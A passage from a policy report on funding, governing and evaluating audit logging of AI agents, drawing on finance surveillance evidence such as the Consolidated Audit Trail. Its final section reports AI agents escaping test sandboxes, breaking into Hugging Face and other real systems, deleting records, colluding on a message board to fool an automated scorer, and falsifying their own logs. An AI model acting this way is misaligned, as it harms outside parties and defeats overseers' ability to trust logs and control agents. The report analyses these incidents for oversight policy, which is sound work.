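It is less clear whether the SEC is ready. Its chair, Paul Atkins, said in August that the agency would evaluate whether it had the resources to take over, according to *US SEC’s Consolidated Audit Trail faces overhaul, Atkins says* (Roland, 2026). Congress could also refuse to fund the system. The SEC has until the end of March 2028 to finish, because the SROs can't bill brokers after that unless the SEC acts again.

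### Paying for records of AI agents

At the CAT's 2025 cost of about $1.60 per million records, a database of 2 billion agent actions a day would cost about $1.2 million a year, and one of 100 billion a day would cost about $59 million. The first figure is too low to plan on, because even a small database needs engineers and security. Neither figure includes AI review of text or a team of investigators.

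The table divides a $60 million annual bill among three invented companies. Alder has revenue of $40 billion and runs 74% of all agent actions. Birch has $10 billion and 25%, and Cedar has $100 million and 1%. The last row covers a system with no central database, in which each company stores its own records and searches them when the authority asks. This is assumed to cost each company $4 million plus a share of the remaining $48 million, based on its number of actions.

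| Who pays | Alder | Birch | Cedar | Taxpayers | Cedar's bill as a share of its revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usage fee per action | $44.4m | $15.0m | $0.6m | $0 | 0.6% |
| Flat levy per company | $20.0m | $20.0m | $20.0m | $0 | 20% |
| Public funding | $0 | $0 | $0 | $60.0m | 0% |
| Each company bears its own costs | $39.5m | $16.0m | $4.5m | $0 | 4.5% |

A flat levy, where every company pays the same amount, is simple but could put Cedar out of business. The largest companies might even welcome an expensive system funded this way, since it would hurt their smaller rivals more.

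The usage fee ties each company's bill to the workload it creates. In the 100-billion-action case, the fee comes to $1.64 per million actions, so an errand of 20 actions would cost about three-thousandths of a cent. That would not discourage anyone from using an agent, but a company could reduce its bill by logging "completed form" as one action instead of twelve, which would make the records less useful. A fee based on revenue would avoid this problem. American telephone companies already pay a share of certain revenues into the Universal Service Fund, which subsidises phone and internet access and is administered by a private non-profit company. The Supreme Court upheld that arrangement in June 2025.

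Public funding would spare the companies the cost, but taxpayers who never use an AI agent would help pay for it. Congress could recover the money through a fee on developers and cloud hosts, just as it uses fees to recover the SEC's budget.

Companies that bear their own costs have good reason to store records cheaply, but also to keep as few as possible and search them badly. The authority has little reason to limit its demands, because it doesn't pay for the extra detail. The SEC was in a similar position with the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT).

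A sensible division would be for companies to pay for their own logging and for Congress to fund any central database, then recover the cost through a revenue-based fee on firms above a certain size. Companies could pass the fee on to customers without doing much harm, because they would not set the budget.

### What AI companies object to

Many AI companies would care less about the cost than about what the records reveal. Business customers put contracts, source code and medical files into these systems, often under agreements that restrict who can see the material. When OpenAI was fighting to withhold ChatGPT conversations from *The New York Times* in November 2025, it said publicly that handing them over would break with normal security practice.

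That objection is a good one against a feed of full text, but weaker against a feed of coded metadata or a demand for the records of one suspicious run. Brokers' clients also value secrecy, since their orders can reveal what they plan to buy next, yet regulators have collected those orders for decades. OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest safety systems also leave the text with the customer.

In its March 2025 submission on the White House's AI Action Plan, Google asked the government to oppose compulsory disclosures that would reveal trade secrets, help competitors copy products or show adversaries how to get around a model's protections. Reasoning traces are especially sensitive because a rival could use them to train a competing model. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, it gave competitive advantage as one reason for hiding the raw traces from users.

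Federal law already exempts confidential business information from public records requests, and an official who unlawfully discloses a trade secret can go to prison for up to a year. Routine reports could also leave out reasoning traces and a model's standing instructions, which an investigator could request when a case required it. These protections would be much less convincing if a rival company helped run the database.

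The risk of a breach is harder to answer. The American Securities Association calls the CAT "a honeypot of sensitive investor information", and a database of agents' activity could attract even more interest from foreign intelligence services. Government agencies have failed to protect sensitive data before. In September 2017 Clayton disclosed that hackers had broken into the SEC's company-filing system the year before. A Treasury official later pleaded guilty to conspiring to leak suspicious activity reports, more than 2,100 of which reached journalists.

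Private companies have breaches too. In November 2025 OpenAI told customers that an intruder had taken names and email addresses from Mixpanel, a company that analysed its web traffic. But a government copy would give attackers a second target, because the companies would still hold their own data. Copying less data is the most effective protection, which is another reason to keep full text out of the database.

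Companies worry about legal liability because incident reports give plaintiffs evidence and because receiving more telemetry can take away a defence. Google argued in its 2025 submission that developers often have little or no visibility into how others use their models and should not be responsible when others misuse them. It added that the companies deploying a model are often better placed to monitor and log it. A developer that received a safety flag for every customer's agent would find it harder to argue that it lacked visibility.

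Congress could bar plaintiffs from using an AI company's incident report in a lawsuit for damages, while still letting them sue and demand the logs. Federal law has a similar rule for plane crashes. Parties cannot use the National Transportation Safety Board's published report on the cause in a lawsuit for damages, but victims can still sue and obtain the underlying evidence. The White House's request that agencies limit regulatory liability for 12 months would help companies with regulators but not with private lawsuits, which may worry them more.

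The companies also want one set of rules. In August 2025 OpenAI wrote to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, asking the state to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU's Code of Practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. Anthropic said it would prefer federal regulation to a patchwork of state laws, but endorsed California's SB 53 the following month because it expected powerful AI to arrive before Washington agreed on rules.

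State laws conflict only modestly so far, because their definitions of an incident nearly match and a company could meet all the deadlines by working to the shortest. California's law also lets the state accept a federal reporting scheme in place of its own if that scheme is at least roughly as strict. Differences between states would become a serious problem if each state demanded its own data feed in its own format. Cancelling state laws before a federal reporting requirement exists would leave the public with less information than it has now.

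Small firms have the strongest complaint about cost. In July 2025 Anthropic proposed a transparency law covering only the largest developers, with suggested thresholds of around $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion in annual research and capital spending. Cedar would be at the revenue threshold. But a broad exemption for small firms would leave gaps, because the firm that built the app used in the roofing errand is small and holds the homeowner's instruction.

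The cloud host could report on the app firm's behalf. Brokers can already hire another company to send their records to the CAT, and small brokers had more time to start reporting. The app firm would then only need to attach a run number, keep its own log for a set period and produce it on request.

### What they have accepted

Companies have agreed to a good deal of outside scrutiny when they can negotiate the terms, as in the CAISI agreements, the White House Accord and the promises to host outside evaluators. Google signed the EU's Code of Practice but warned that requirements exposing trade secrets could slow AI development in Europe. Meta refused to sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the AI Act.

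OpenAI's submission on the AI Action Plan asked for a voluntary partnership with the federal government and relief from state laws. Anthropic has gone further by endorsing a state law that requires incident reports and includes fines. None of these commitments includes a continuous feed of customers' agent activity. The companies have accepted tests, summaries and visits, which leave the logs under their control.

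### A self-regulator for AI

Some proposals would put a private body between the companies and the government. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed "regulatory markets" in 2019. The government would set the results it wanted and license private regulators to achieve them. Each AI company would have to choose a regulator and pay for its services. A California bill from 2025, SB 813, would have the state approve private organisations to certify AI developers. Certified companies would gain some protection in lawsuits over harm their systems caused.

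An AI self-regulatory organisation on the financial model would resemble FINRA. Congress would require every large developer and host to join, and members' fees would fund the organisation. It would write logging standards, collect and search the records, and fine members that broke the rules. A federal agency would approve its rules and hear appeals. The organisation's staff could probably earn more than civil servants and would know the technology better than most of them. The companies might also share more with a body they helped to design.

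The CAT's history suggests that AI companies should be kept away from the monitoring system's budget and data. If each licensed company had one vote, a large developer could gain votes by creating subsidiaries, as the exchange groups have in effect done. The SEC describes a better arrangement in a separate plan for public stock-price data, which gives each corporate group one vote and a second if its market share stays above 15%. Even that arrangement would leave a handful of frontier developers in charge of an AI body. App firms, business customers and the public would need voting seats, which Congress would have to write into the statute to avoid the problem that keeps brokers off the CAT's committee.

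Access to the records would be even more sensitive. Competing exchanges can all use CAT data to police their markets. A developer that could search its rivals' logs would learn who their customers were and which products were growing. Only the organisation's own staff should see the records, and none of those staff should be on loan from members.

The organisation's members would also need to lose money if they missed the deadline. The self-regulatory organisations took 12 years to finish the Consolidated Audit Trail, and the SEC did not tie the costs they could recover to meeting deadlines until the eighth year. An AI law could tie money to deadlines from the start, for example by making the largest developers pay the whole cost of any delay.

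Finally, a private body can punish its members only under real government supervision. In November 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington held that FINRA probably could not expel a broker, Alpine Securities, before the SEC had reviewed the decision, because the Constitution limits how much power Congress can give private organisations. An AI self-regulator trying to shut down a member's agents would face the same challenge, so the supervising agency would need enough staff to review such orders quickly.

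## Whether reporting and surveillance catch misconduct in finance

The number of cases regulators bring doesn't show how much abuse they miss. The SEC brought 51 insider trading cases in 2018 and 30 in 2019, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Common is Insider Trading?*. Insider trading may have become less common, or the SEC may have caught less of it. To judge whether a reporting rule or a database works, researchers first have to estimate how much abuse nobody prosecuted.

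### Estimating the hidden abuse

Detection-controlled estimation is a method that jointly models who commits an offence and which offenders get caught. Comerton-Forde and Putniņš explain it in *Stock Price Manipulation* (2012) with an invented population of 100 people. Twenty of them manipulate share prices, ten with high IQs and ten with low IQs. Regulators catch nine of the low-IQ manipulators but only one of the high-IQ ones. Anyone who counted convictions would conclude that 10% of people are manipulators and that people with high IQs rarely manipulate prices.

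Now suppose manipulators are unusually willing to take risks, and each group contains ten risk-takers. In the low-IQ group, nine of the ten have been convicted. If the same 90% applies to the risk-takers in the high-IQ group, nine of them are probably manipulators too. This raises the estimate to 18, close to the true 20.

The real model uses many traits of shares and trading days, at least one of which must affect only the chance of an offence or only the chance of detection. Events after the trade are useful for this. If a price jumps and falls back the next morning, regulators may notice, but the trader could not have known this would happen when deciding to break the law.

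Comerton-Forde and Putniņš studied closing prices, the last prices of the day, which determine the reported performance of many investment funds. A fund manager might buy heavily in the final minutes of a quarter to make the fund look better. They examined American and Canadian prosecutions from 1997 to 2009. Eight cases had enough data, covering 184 instances of manipulation, each involving one share on one day. They compared these with about 1.25 million other closing prices. Using a model, they estimated that traders had manipulated about 1.1% of closing prices and regulators had prosecuted 0.004%, leaving more than 300 unprosecuted instances for every prosecuted one.

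The model treats detection and prosecution as one step, so that ratio does not measure how often surveillance software fails. Regulators told the researchers that they leave much of the manipulation they detect unprosecuted. Heavy buying before the close can be innocent, and proving intent often requires a recorded call or an email. Manipulators also trade cautiously to avoid alerts. On the 1% of share-days when manipulation was most likely, the estimated chance that an alert would expose it was 0.06%, compared with 4.5% on other days. These estimates rest on only eight legal cases, so the exact ratio is less reliable than the finding that most manipulation went unpunished.

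In *How much insider trading happens in stock markets?*, Patel and Putniņš (2021) applied the method to 453 prosecuted American cases from 1996 to 2016. They estimated that insiders had traded illegally before one in five takeovers and one in 20 quarterly earnings announcements, and that regulators detected and prosecuted about 14% of this trading. The abstract gives a more cautious estimate, that there was "at least four times" as much insider trading as prosecutions suggest.

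A third study, *Informed Options Trading prior to Takeover Announcements* (Augustin, Brenner and Subrahmanyam, 2017), looked directly for suspicious trades before 1,859 American takeovers from 1996 to 2012. A call option gives its owner the right to buy a share at a fixed price, so it is a cheap way to bet on a takeover. Options trading was abnormally heavy in the 30 days before 467 of the announcements. A statistical test at the study's 5% threshold would flag about 93 takeovers by chance, so chance cannot explain most of the 467. The researchers then excluded takeovers where news, rumours, share trading or other public information might have tipped traders off, which left 236.

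The SEC had sued over insider trading in 43 (9%) of the 467 takeovers with abnormal options trading, barely more than the rate of about 8% for all takeovers in the sample. The researchers suggest that regulators may have overlooked a useful signal. An early version of the study found that the SEC took 756 days on average to announce a case, according to Fortune (2014). Augustin nonetheless told IR Magazine (*Shining a light on insider trading during M&A*, 2014) that the regulator was not necessarily failing.

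| Study | What it counts | Share with estimated or suspected abuse | Share of that abuse prosecuted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comerton-Forde and Putniņš | Closing prices, US and Canada | About 1.1% | About 0.4% |
| Patel and Putniņš | US takeovers | 20% (95% range: 16% to 23%) | 14% (12% to 16%) |
| Patel and Putniņš | US earnings announcements | 5% (3% to 9%) | 14% (11% to 17%) |
| Augustin and colleagues | US takeovers with abnormal options trading | 25% | 9% |

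The low figure for closing prices is partly due to how the study counts instances. A fund manager who pushes up the prices of ten stocks at the end of each of ten quarters creates 100 instances, while a ring of insiders trading before one takeover counts as one. None of the samples extends past 2016, so they cannot show whether the CAT, which brokers began reporting to in 2020, has improved detection.

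### How much use investigators make of suspicious activity reports

American firms filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports (SARs) in the 2025 financial year, up from 4.3 million three years earlier, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). The review gives several measures of how investigators use SARs, but not the share that contributed to a case.

The most useful figures come from criminal investigators at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency. In 88.6% of the cases the investigators opened in 2025, FinCEN already held at least one report on the main suspect. These reports include SARs and the routine reports that firms must file on cash transactions above $10,000. But only 11.7% of investigations began with a report. In 89.3% of those, the report was a SAR, so SARs started about one investigation in ten. At the recent rate of roughly 2,600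 investigations a year, that would be about 270 a year.

According to the IRS, 99% of its refund-fraud cases had a report linked to the main suspect, but those reports did not necessarily expose the fraud. Investigators routinely search the database of reports for people they already suspect, and anyone who handles a lot of cash is likely to be in it.

The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, cites the 11.7% figure as evidence that the reports have become less valuable for the fourth year in a row. That test is too harsh, because a report that reveals a hidden bank account can be decisive in a case that started elsewhere. In FinCEN's own survey of about 1,400 users, 90% said the data had helped them find new leads, but FinCEN warns that low response rates may make the survey less useful.

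The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found in *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) that law enforcement had used FinCEN's main portal to open 5.4% of the 167 million cash reports filed from 2014 to 2023. The figure for SARs could be quite different, since firms file them only when something looks wrong.

The number of reports opened is also a poor measure of how many are used. Investigators can download 5,000 at once without reading any, or find what they need on a results page without opening the report. Only an estimated 13% of the agencies track their use of cash reports. The Justice Department must compile statistics on how reports contribute to cases, but GAO found that the department's first attempt left out two agencies that had relevant data. FinCEN receives "limited data" on what police do with the reports, according to ABA Banking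 Journal's *Government watchdog* (2022).

In 2017, 19 institutions surveyed by the Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks, reviewed about 16 million alerts and filed more than 640,000 suspicious activity reports (SARs), or one for every 25 alerts. Among the banks that kept track, a median of 4% of SARs prompted a follow-up from law enforcement. The true rate of use is probably higher, because the institute wants lighter rules and police can use a SAR without contacting the bank.

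An AI incident database could avoid this uncertainty if each report had a number and investigators had to record which reports they used and what resulted. These requirements would be much harder to add after millions of reports had arrived.

### Why penalties lead firms to report too much

A bank can face a huge fine for missing a money launderer, but filing an unnecessary suspicious activity report takes only a little staff time and carries no comparable penalty. FinCEN imposed more than $1.3 billion in civil penalties in the 2025 financial year, nearly all of it on TD Bank, which had left most of its transactions out of its monitoring system.

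Suppose that filing costs a bank *c*, and that the customer's activity is criminal with probability *p*. If the bank stays silent about a crime, regulators will discover and punish this with probability *q*, and the penalty will be *L*. Filing is the cheaper choice when:

*p* > *c* / (*qL*)

If a report costs a bank $200, regulators catch 2% of failures to report and the penalty is $1 million, the bank should file whenever the chance of a crime is above 1%. If the penalty rises to $10 million, the threshold falls to 0.1%. Nearly all the extra reports will concern innocent customers, and investigators will have to find the useful ones among them.

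*A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (2011), by the economist Előd Takáts, models how very high fines can make banks report so much that the government learns less. Takáts proposed lower fines and a fee for each report. The model shows that over-reporting can make a system worse, but not that it has done so in practice. The number of reports filed in the United States has nevertheless continued to grow.

If Congress had doubled the minimum transaction sizes for reporting, banks would have filed 65% fewer cash reports in 2018 but only 21% fewer suspicious activity reports (SARs), according to a FinCEN analysis cited by GAO. Police told GAO they generally opposed raising the minimums because they would lose information.

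AI companies could have the opposite incentive, because they would be reporting their own products. If reporting a rogue agent cost a company $500,000 in lawsuits and lost business, and the other figures stayed the same, silence would be cheaper even if the company was certain of the misconduct, because the expected penalty would be only $20,000. California's maximum penalty for a missed report is also $1 million, so a company's decision would depend heavily on how likely the state was to find out. Giving an authority its own access to the logs could raise that likelihood.

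Britain's suspicious transaction and order reports (STORs) cover only market abuse. Each year, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has typically received several thousand STORs and opened at most a few dozen market-abuse investigations. The other reports may still be useful, since one investigation can draw on several reports about the same trader, and some reports may help the FCA later.

The FCA also publishes the share of takeover announcements that follow an unusual price movement, as a rough measure of insider dealing. It fell from about 30% in 2009 to about 10% in 2018. STORs in their present form began in 2016, so they cannot explain most of that fall, and Britain had also started to bring criminal cases against insider dealers. The measure can also pick up price movements caused by press leaks and correct guesses.

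### What trading data has added

In May 2016 a plumber named Gary Pusey pleaded guilty to insider trading. A friend who worked at Barclays had tipped him off about coming mergers. An SEC data team had noticed that Pusey made well-timed share purchases before at least ten deals, according to Fortune's *Here’s How the SEC Is Using Big Data to Catch Insider Trading* (2016). Pusey then co-operated with prosecutors, who charged the friend.

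The team had no continuous feed, so it searched 10 billion rows of blue-sheet data left over from earlier investigations. One suspicious trade before a merger might be luck, but ten are hard to explain that way. The team could detect such patterns because the SEC had kept the old records. An authority that deleted agent logs after each inquiry would lose the ability to detect patterns that span several inquiries.

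Data mining of this kind had started nine insider trading cases by November 2016, about 7% of those the SEC had brought since 2014. Investigations more often began with an informant's tip or a referral from FINRA. That 7% understates the value of trading data, since FINRA makes many of its referrals after its own surveillance finds unusual trades. *US SEC charges 11 with insider trading* describes two alleged schemes found through surveillance of trading before takeovers. The SEC's data team has since become more productive. The law firm Norris McLaughlin counted five cases in the last week of July 2022 alone.

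In December 2022 the SEC brought a case against Lawrence Billimek, a trader at a large asset manager, and Alan Williams, a retired trader. It alleged that Billimek told Williams about the firm's large orders in advance, and that Williams made at least $47 million by trading ahead of them. The SEC said its staff used data from the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) to find Williams's trades and work out how the scheme made money.

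The case shows that the CAT was useful but not that it was necessary. Williams's profits came from completed trades, which also appear in blue sheets, so investigators could in principle have built the case by asking the right brokers for those records. The CAT probably saved them time. It should help more in spoofing cases, which blue sheets cannot reveal.

No one appears to have published an estimate of how many cases the CAT has made possible. The SEC says the CAT is now the only source of order-level data across markets, which is a reason to expect benefits but does not measure them. After the SEC cut the system's requirements and removed personal data, the Committee on Capital Markets Regulation (2026), a research group with many members from the finance industry, wrote that core surveillance had not suffered, but it cited the SEC's orders rather than a before-and-after test. The SEC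 could test what the CAT adds by giving analysts only the blue sheets for a sample of closed cases and asking how many they could still detect.

Spoofing in futures markets shows that complete data does not guarantee quick detection. A futures exchange records every order on its own market, including cancelled ones, yet Mark describes a scheme that lasted almost four years and involved thousands of false orders. Another enforcement action concerned more than 36,000 such orders. Congress did not expressly ban spoofing until 2010, which partly explains why earlier schemes went unpunished. Regulators need a clearly defined offence as well as a log, and they don't yet have such a definition for most misconduct by AI agents.

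### Comparisons between countries

Aitken, Cumming and Zhan (2015) compared 22 stock exchanges from January 2003 to June 2011. They scored each exchange on how detailed its trading rules were and how closely it watched for violations. Exchanges with more detailed rules and closer surveillance had fewer suspected insider trading cases, but the average profit per case was larger. The rules and surveillance may have deterred small offenders, leaving only people with more to gain.

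The study is weak evidence of cause and effect because an exchange that improves its surveillance may also attract better companies or gain a tougher national regulator. The suspected cases are inferred from unusual price and volume data, so some may be innocent, and insiders who learn to trade less conspicuously will drop out of the count.

Christensen, Hail and Leuz (2016) better isolated the effect of regulation by comparing European countries that had put two EU directives, on market abuse and company disclosure, into national law with countries that had not yet done so. Adoption dates varied, often because of countries' legislative calendars. Markets became more liquid after adoption, so investors could trade more cheaply and easily. The gains were larger in countries that implemented the rules more strictly and already had strong regulation.

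This is good evidence that enforced regulation improves markets, but not direct evidence that surveillance catches offenders. The study measured liquidity rather than abuse, and the market abuse directive introduced reports of suspicious transactions along with many other changes. The more useful lesson for AI is that the same legal text had different effects depending on which regulator enforced it.

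Comerton-Forde and Putniņš also estimated that a 1% increase in a regulator's budget per listed share reduced closing-price manipulation by 2.0% and raised the rate of prosecution by 1.5%. These estimates rely mostly on changes over time, and technology and law were changing too, which may explain part of the effect. But governments may also increase budgets when manipulation worsens, which would make the deterrent effect look smaller than it is.

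The clearest evidence of deterrence comes from the FBI's arrest of Raj Rajaratnam, a hedge-fund manager, in October 2009, at the start of a campaign that produced 93 convictions by 2013. In a study summarised on CLS Blue Sky Blog, Oleg Bondarenko and Dmitriy Muravyev examined whether options trades predicted share prices before and after the arrest. Before it, shares in the large American companies whose options buyers were most pessimistic did 0.24 percentage points worse over the following week than shares in those whose buyers were most optimistic. This difference disappeared after the arrest.

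Investors who relied on public information had no reason to stop trading, so the most likely explanation is that people with inside information were scared off. But this is a single event soon after a financial crisis, and the researchers say they cannot rule out every other explanation. Any deterrent effect came from the prospect of prison rather than from a new database, since prosecutors had built the Rajaratnam case largely on wiretaps and co-operating witnesses.

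### Whistleblowers, journalists and other sources

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined who exposed each of 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004, and found that no single group dominated.

| Who exposed the fraud | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Industry regulators, such as those for energy or medicines | 13% |
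| Journalists | 13% |
| Auditors | 10% |
| The SEC | 7% |

Financial rewards made employees more likely to expose fraud. Employees brought 41% of cases to light in health care, where those who expose fraud against the government can receive a share of what it recovers, compared with 14% in other industries. Most of the frauds involved false accounts and misleading statements to investors, which trading data would rarely reveal, so the SEC's 7% is weak evidence of how well market surveillance works.

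*How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (2023), a newer study by the same three researchers, estimates that only about a third of corporate frauds come to light. After the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, its former clients had to find new auditors and faced unusually close scrutiny, so a larger share of their frauds should have come out. The researchers compared these companies with others to estimate how much fraud normally stays hidden.

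Since 2010, American law has offered rewards to people who report securities violations to the SEC. Patel and Putniņš found that insider trading became less common after the programme began and that regulators caught more of it. By 2016 the SEC had received more than 14,000 tips, of which about 1,000 concerned insider trading. The researchers consider the programme a success, but it started less than a year after Rajaratnam's arrest, so a simple before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of rewards from the effect of 93 convictions.

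Tips also need someone to check them. The SEC received six substantial complaints about Bernard Madoff's investment business between 1992 and 2008, including several from the analyst Harry Markopolos, and opened investigations and examinations. Its inspector general later found that staff had never properly verified Madoff's trades with an independent party. Madoff had invented the trades, so records from the clearing house that would have held the shares could have confirmed Markopolos's suspicions and ended the fraud.

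When AI companies deploy models internally, employees may be the only people outside management who could notice a false or incomplete report. A regulator that received a tip from an employee would still need access to the logs to verify it.

### Event reports compared with a continuous feed

Event reports work best when the meaning of an action depends on facts that only the firm knows. For example, a bank clerk may realise that a small café is depositing more cash than it could earn. A continuous feed is best for detecting patterns that no single firm can see, such as spoofing across two exchanges. Most misconduct by AI agents resembles the café case, but a feed of payments, deletions and logins could expose schemes that individual companies miss.

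On-request access can serve some of the same purposes. In the 2025 financial year, FinCEN sent American financial institutions 1,065 requests from law enforcement about 6,883 suspects, and the institutions reported 64,259 matches. This let the authorities search thousands of firms' records without holding a copy of them all. But they needed a suspect first, so this method could not have found Gary Pusey.

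The speed of reporting also matters. In 2025, victims and police reported losses of $362.6 million to a FinCEN programme that helps victims of online fraud recover stolen money, and FinCEN's partners froze half of that. A government relying on a feed as slow as the CAT could not stop an agent mid-task, so the company running the agent would have to.

No study cited here isolates the deterrent effect of a continuous feed. The evidence supports prosecution and well-funded regulators as deterrents, and a feed could help by making cases easier to prove. Reporting rules do change behaviour, but they push some crime into a form that is easier to see rather than preventing it. Most of the law enforcement officials GAO interviewed said that criminals adapt to avoid the report required for cash transactions over $10,000, for example by splitting deposits. Banks then report the splitting in suspicious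 activity reports, where it appeared more than 900,000 times a year from 2019 to 2023.

Monitoring would mainly deter the companies and people responsible for an AI agent, since the threat of prison does not deter the agent itself. They would need to believe that the authority could detect misconduct and would act on it.

A continuous feed is most clearly useful for reconstructing events after something has gone wrong, because investigators do not need to have known in advance which records would matter. In January 2021, small investors drove up the share price of GameStop, a video-game retailer, and many people attributed the rise to hedge funds that had bet against the company and were rushing to buy back shares. SEC staff used data from the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) in their report that October. The data showed that the number of accounts trading the shares had grown from under 10,000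 to nearly 900,000 in a month, and that those hedge funds and other short sellers made only a small part of the total purchases. Event reports could not have shown this, because most of the trading was lawful and nobody had a duty to report it.

The report still took more than eight months, longer than the official account of the 2010 flash crash took, so the gain was in detail, not speed. A similar inquiry into thousands of interacting agents would also need records of the agents that behaved normally, which a company that kept only flagged runs could not supply.

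## What deployment records have revealed about AI misconduct

The best-documented cases of AI agents going beyond their instructions happened in 2026, during companies' own tests. The companies found most of these cases weeks or months later, after something prompted a search of old logs. Records of customers' use have mainly revealed people using models to commit crimes.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

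In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well its models could attack software. To measure their full ability, it turned off the safety filters that normally block hacking, and it ran the agents in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to the technical report OpenAI published in August, they ran their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and downloaded four private code repositories. An unreleased research model did most of this, with some help from GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale to the public.

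Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first, and announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out the whole intrusion. The next day OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked Hugging Face whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

On 19 July an alert about OpenAI's internal systems led its staff to the hacking test. A day later they found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files that the agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials and had found the name of an OpenAI server during its own investigation. The companies had to compare records to learn that they were investigating the same attack.

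OpenAI had seen signs of trouble for almost two months, as the timeline in its report shows.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Agents were still using message boards a month later |
| 27 June | A security alert led responders to agents using such a board during a hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
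| 5 July | Responders found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal service | OpenAI took the service offline, made repairs and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert revealed agents attacking OpenAI's internal systems | OpenAI stopped the test and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

The logs existed, the alerts worked and people investigated them. But the managers in charge of incident response did not know in early July that the message board existed or why it mattered. OpenAI acknowledges that some of the early signals could have led to a faster response.

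The first known warning to a government came from the victim, Hugging Face, which reported the break-in to law enforcement before anyone had identified the attacker. On 23 July, The National (2026) could not establish whether OpenAI had told federal agencies. An OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had been in touch with law enforcement and other authorities, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

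### What the agents' transcripts showed

The fullest outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and worked with about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning traces, and more than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them used the board and about 700 joined the attack.

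OpenAI first reported that the agents were looking for the answers to their test, but the reasoning traces led METR to conclude that they mainly wanted to find out how the test was scored. Many had tasks that were impossible to complete, and they were looking for a general way to fool the automated scorer. OpenAI's figures support this conclusion, as 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The traces also showed that agents recognised the attack as outside their task and joined in anyway. In network records alone, the attack would have looked much like ordinary data theft.

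The transcripts were not completely reliable, because some agents had learned to make the log show one tool call while a different one ran. METR found falsified entries in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, and knew of several more that its search had missed. All the examples it found were small experiments, and the agents wrote that they aimed to deceive the scorer, not human investigators. OpenAI wrote that it had observed no tampering that affected the logs its scorers and monitors use. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding, unless the monitors use a different record from the one METR received.

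The transcripts also included only approximate times for the start and end of each run, and none for individual actions. OpenAI told METR that it could not reconstruct them within the time and computing available, so METR estimated them and checked its method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved. METR also estimated that its transcripts held only a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

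METR used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits from OpenAI, mostly to have AI models read the transcripts. These models tended to adopt the point of view of the agents in the transcripts. One model's description of an agent's deceptive attempt to change Hugging Face's code did not make clear that the attempt was malicious.

OpenAI also set the limits of the investigation. METR concentrated on 7 to 13 July. The training runs in May, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems and the company's response were out of scope. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report, although METR wrote that the report noted any omission important to its conclusions. METR also disclosed that, while editing, it was conscious of not wanting to discourage other companies from inviting investigators in. Its report is therefore good evidence of what the agents did that week, but the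 public must rely mainly on OpenAI's own account of how it handled the earlier warnings.

Outside records provide a partial check on a developer's own logs. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of the attacker's actions between 9 and 13 July from logs the agents had left on another company's computing service. An authority that could see only OpenAI's logs would not have had this second account.

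### What other companies found when they looked

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched its own test records. It announced three break-ins on 30 July and a fourth on 9 September. In each case, Anthropic had told the model it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected.

In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then used a login from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, copied user data in bulk and deleted records. An unreleased research model broke into outsiders' accounts but stopped when it recognised that they were real. In the fourth case, from January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems after being unable to abandon its task.

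In its July announcement, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had written that their targets were simulated. By its September announcement, it had tested the models on altered versions of the same transcripts and concluded that they had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. If California's 15-day deadline had applied, the state would have received the earlier, more reassuring explanation. A reporting law therefore needs to require updates as well as a first report.

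Nobody outside Anthropic knows whether the company could have found the break-ins earlier. In a follow-up letter, the Office of Rep. Casar asked whether anyone had noticed unexpected network traffic before 23 July and who was responsible for reviewing the logs. Anthropic's reply to an earlier letter had not addressed the question. An authority with a legal right to the logs would not have had to rely on the company to answer.

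In July, KQED pointed out that silence from Google DeepMind, Meta and other developers did not mean they had had no such incidents. By late August, Meta had confirmed that one of its models had also hacked a real system before release, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In September, Google confirmed break-ins during its own tests. The Decoder reports that METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies and wants companies to log them systematically.

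Any total depends on what counts as an incident. The Hugging Face break-in could be counted as one incident, or as 700 if counted by agent, or 17,600 if counted by action. Anthropic's four break-ins involved seven runs. A figure in the thousands could therefore describe a few serious events or many trivial ones.

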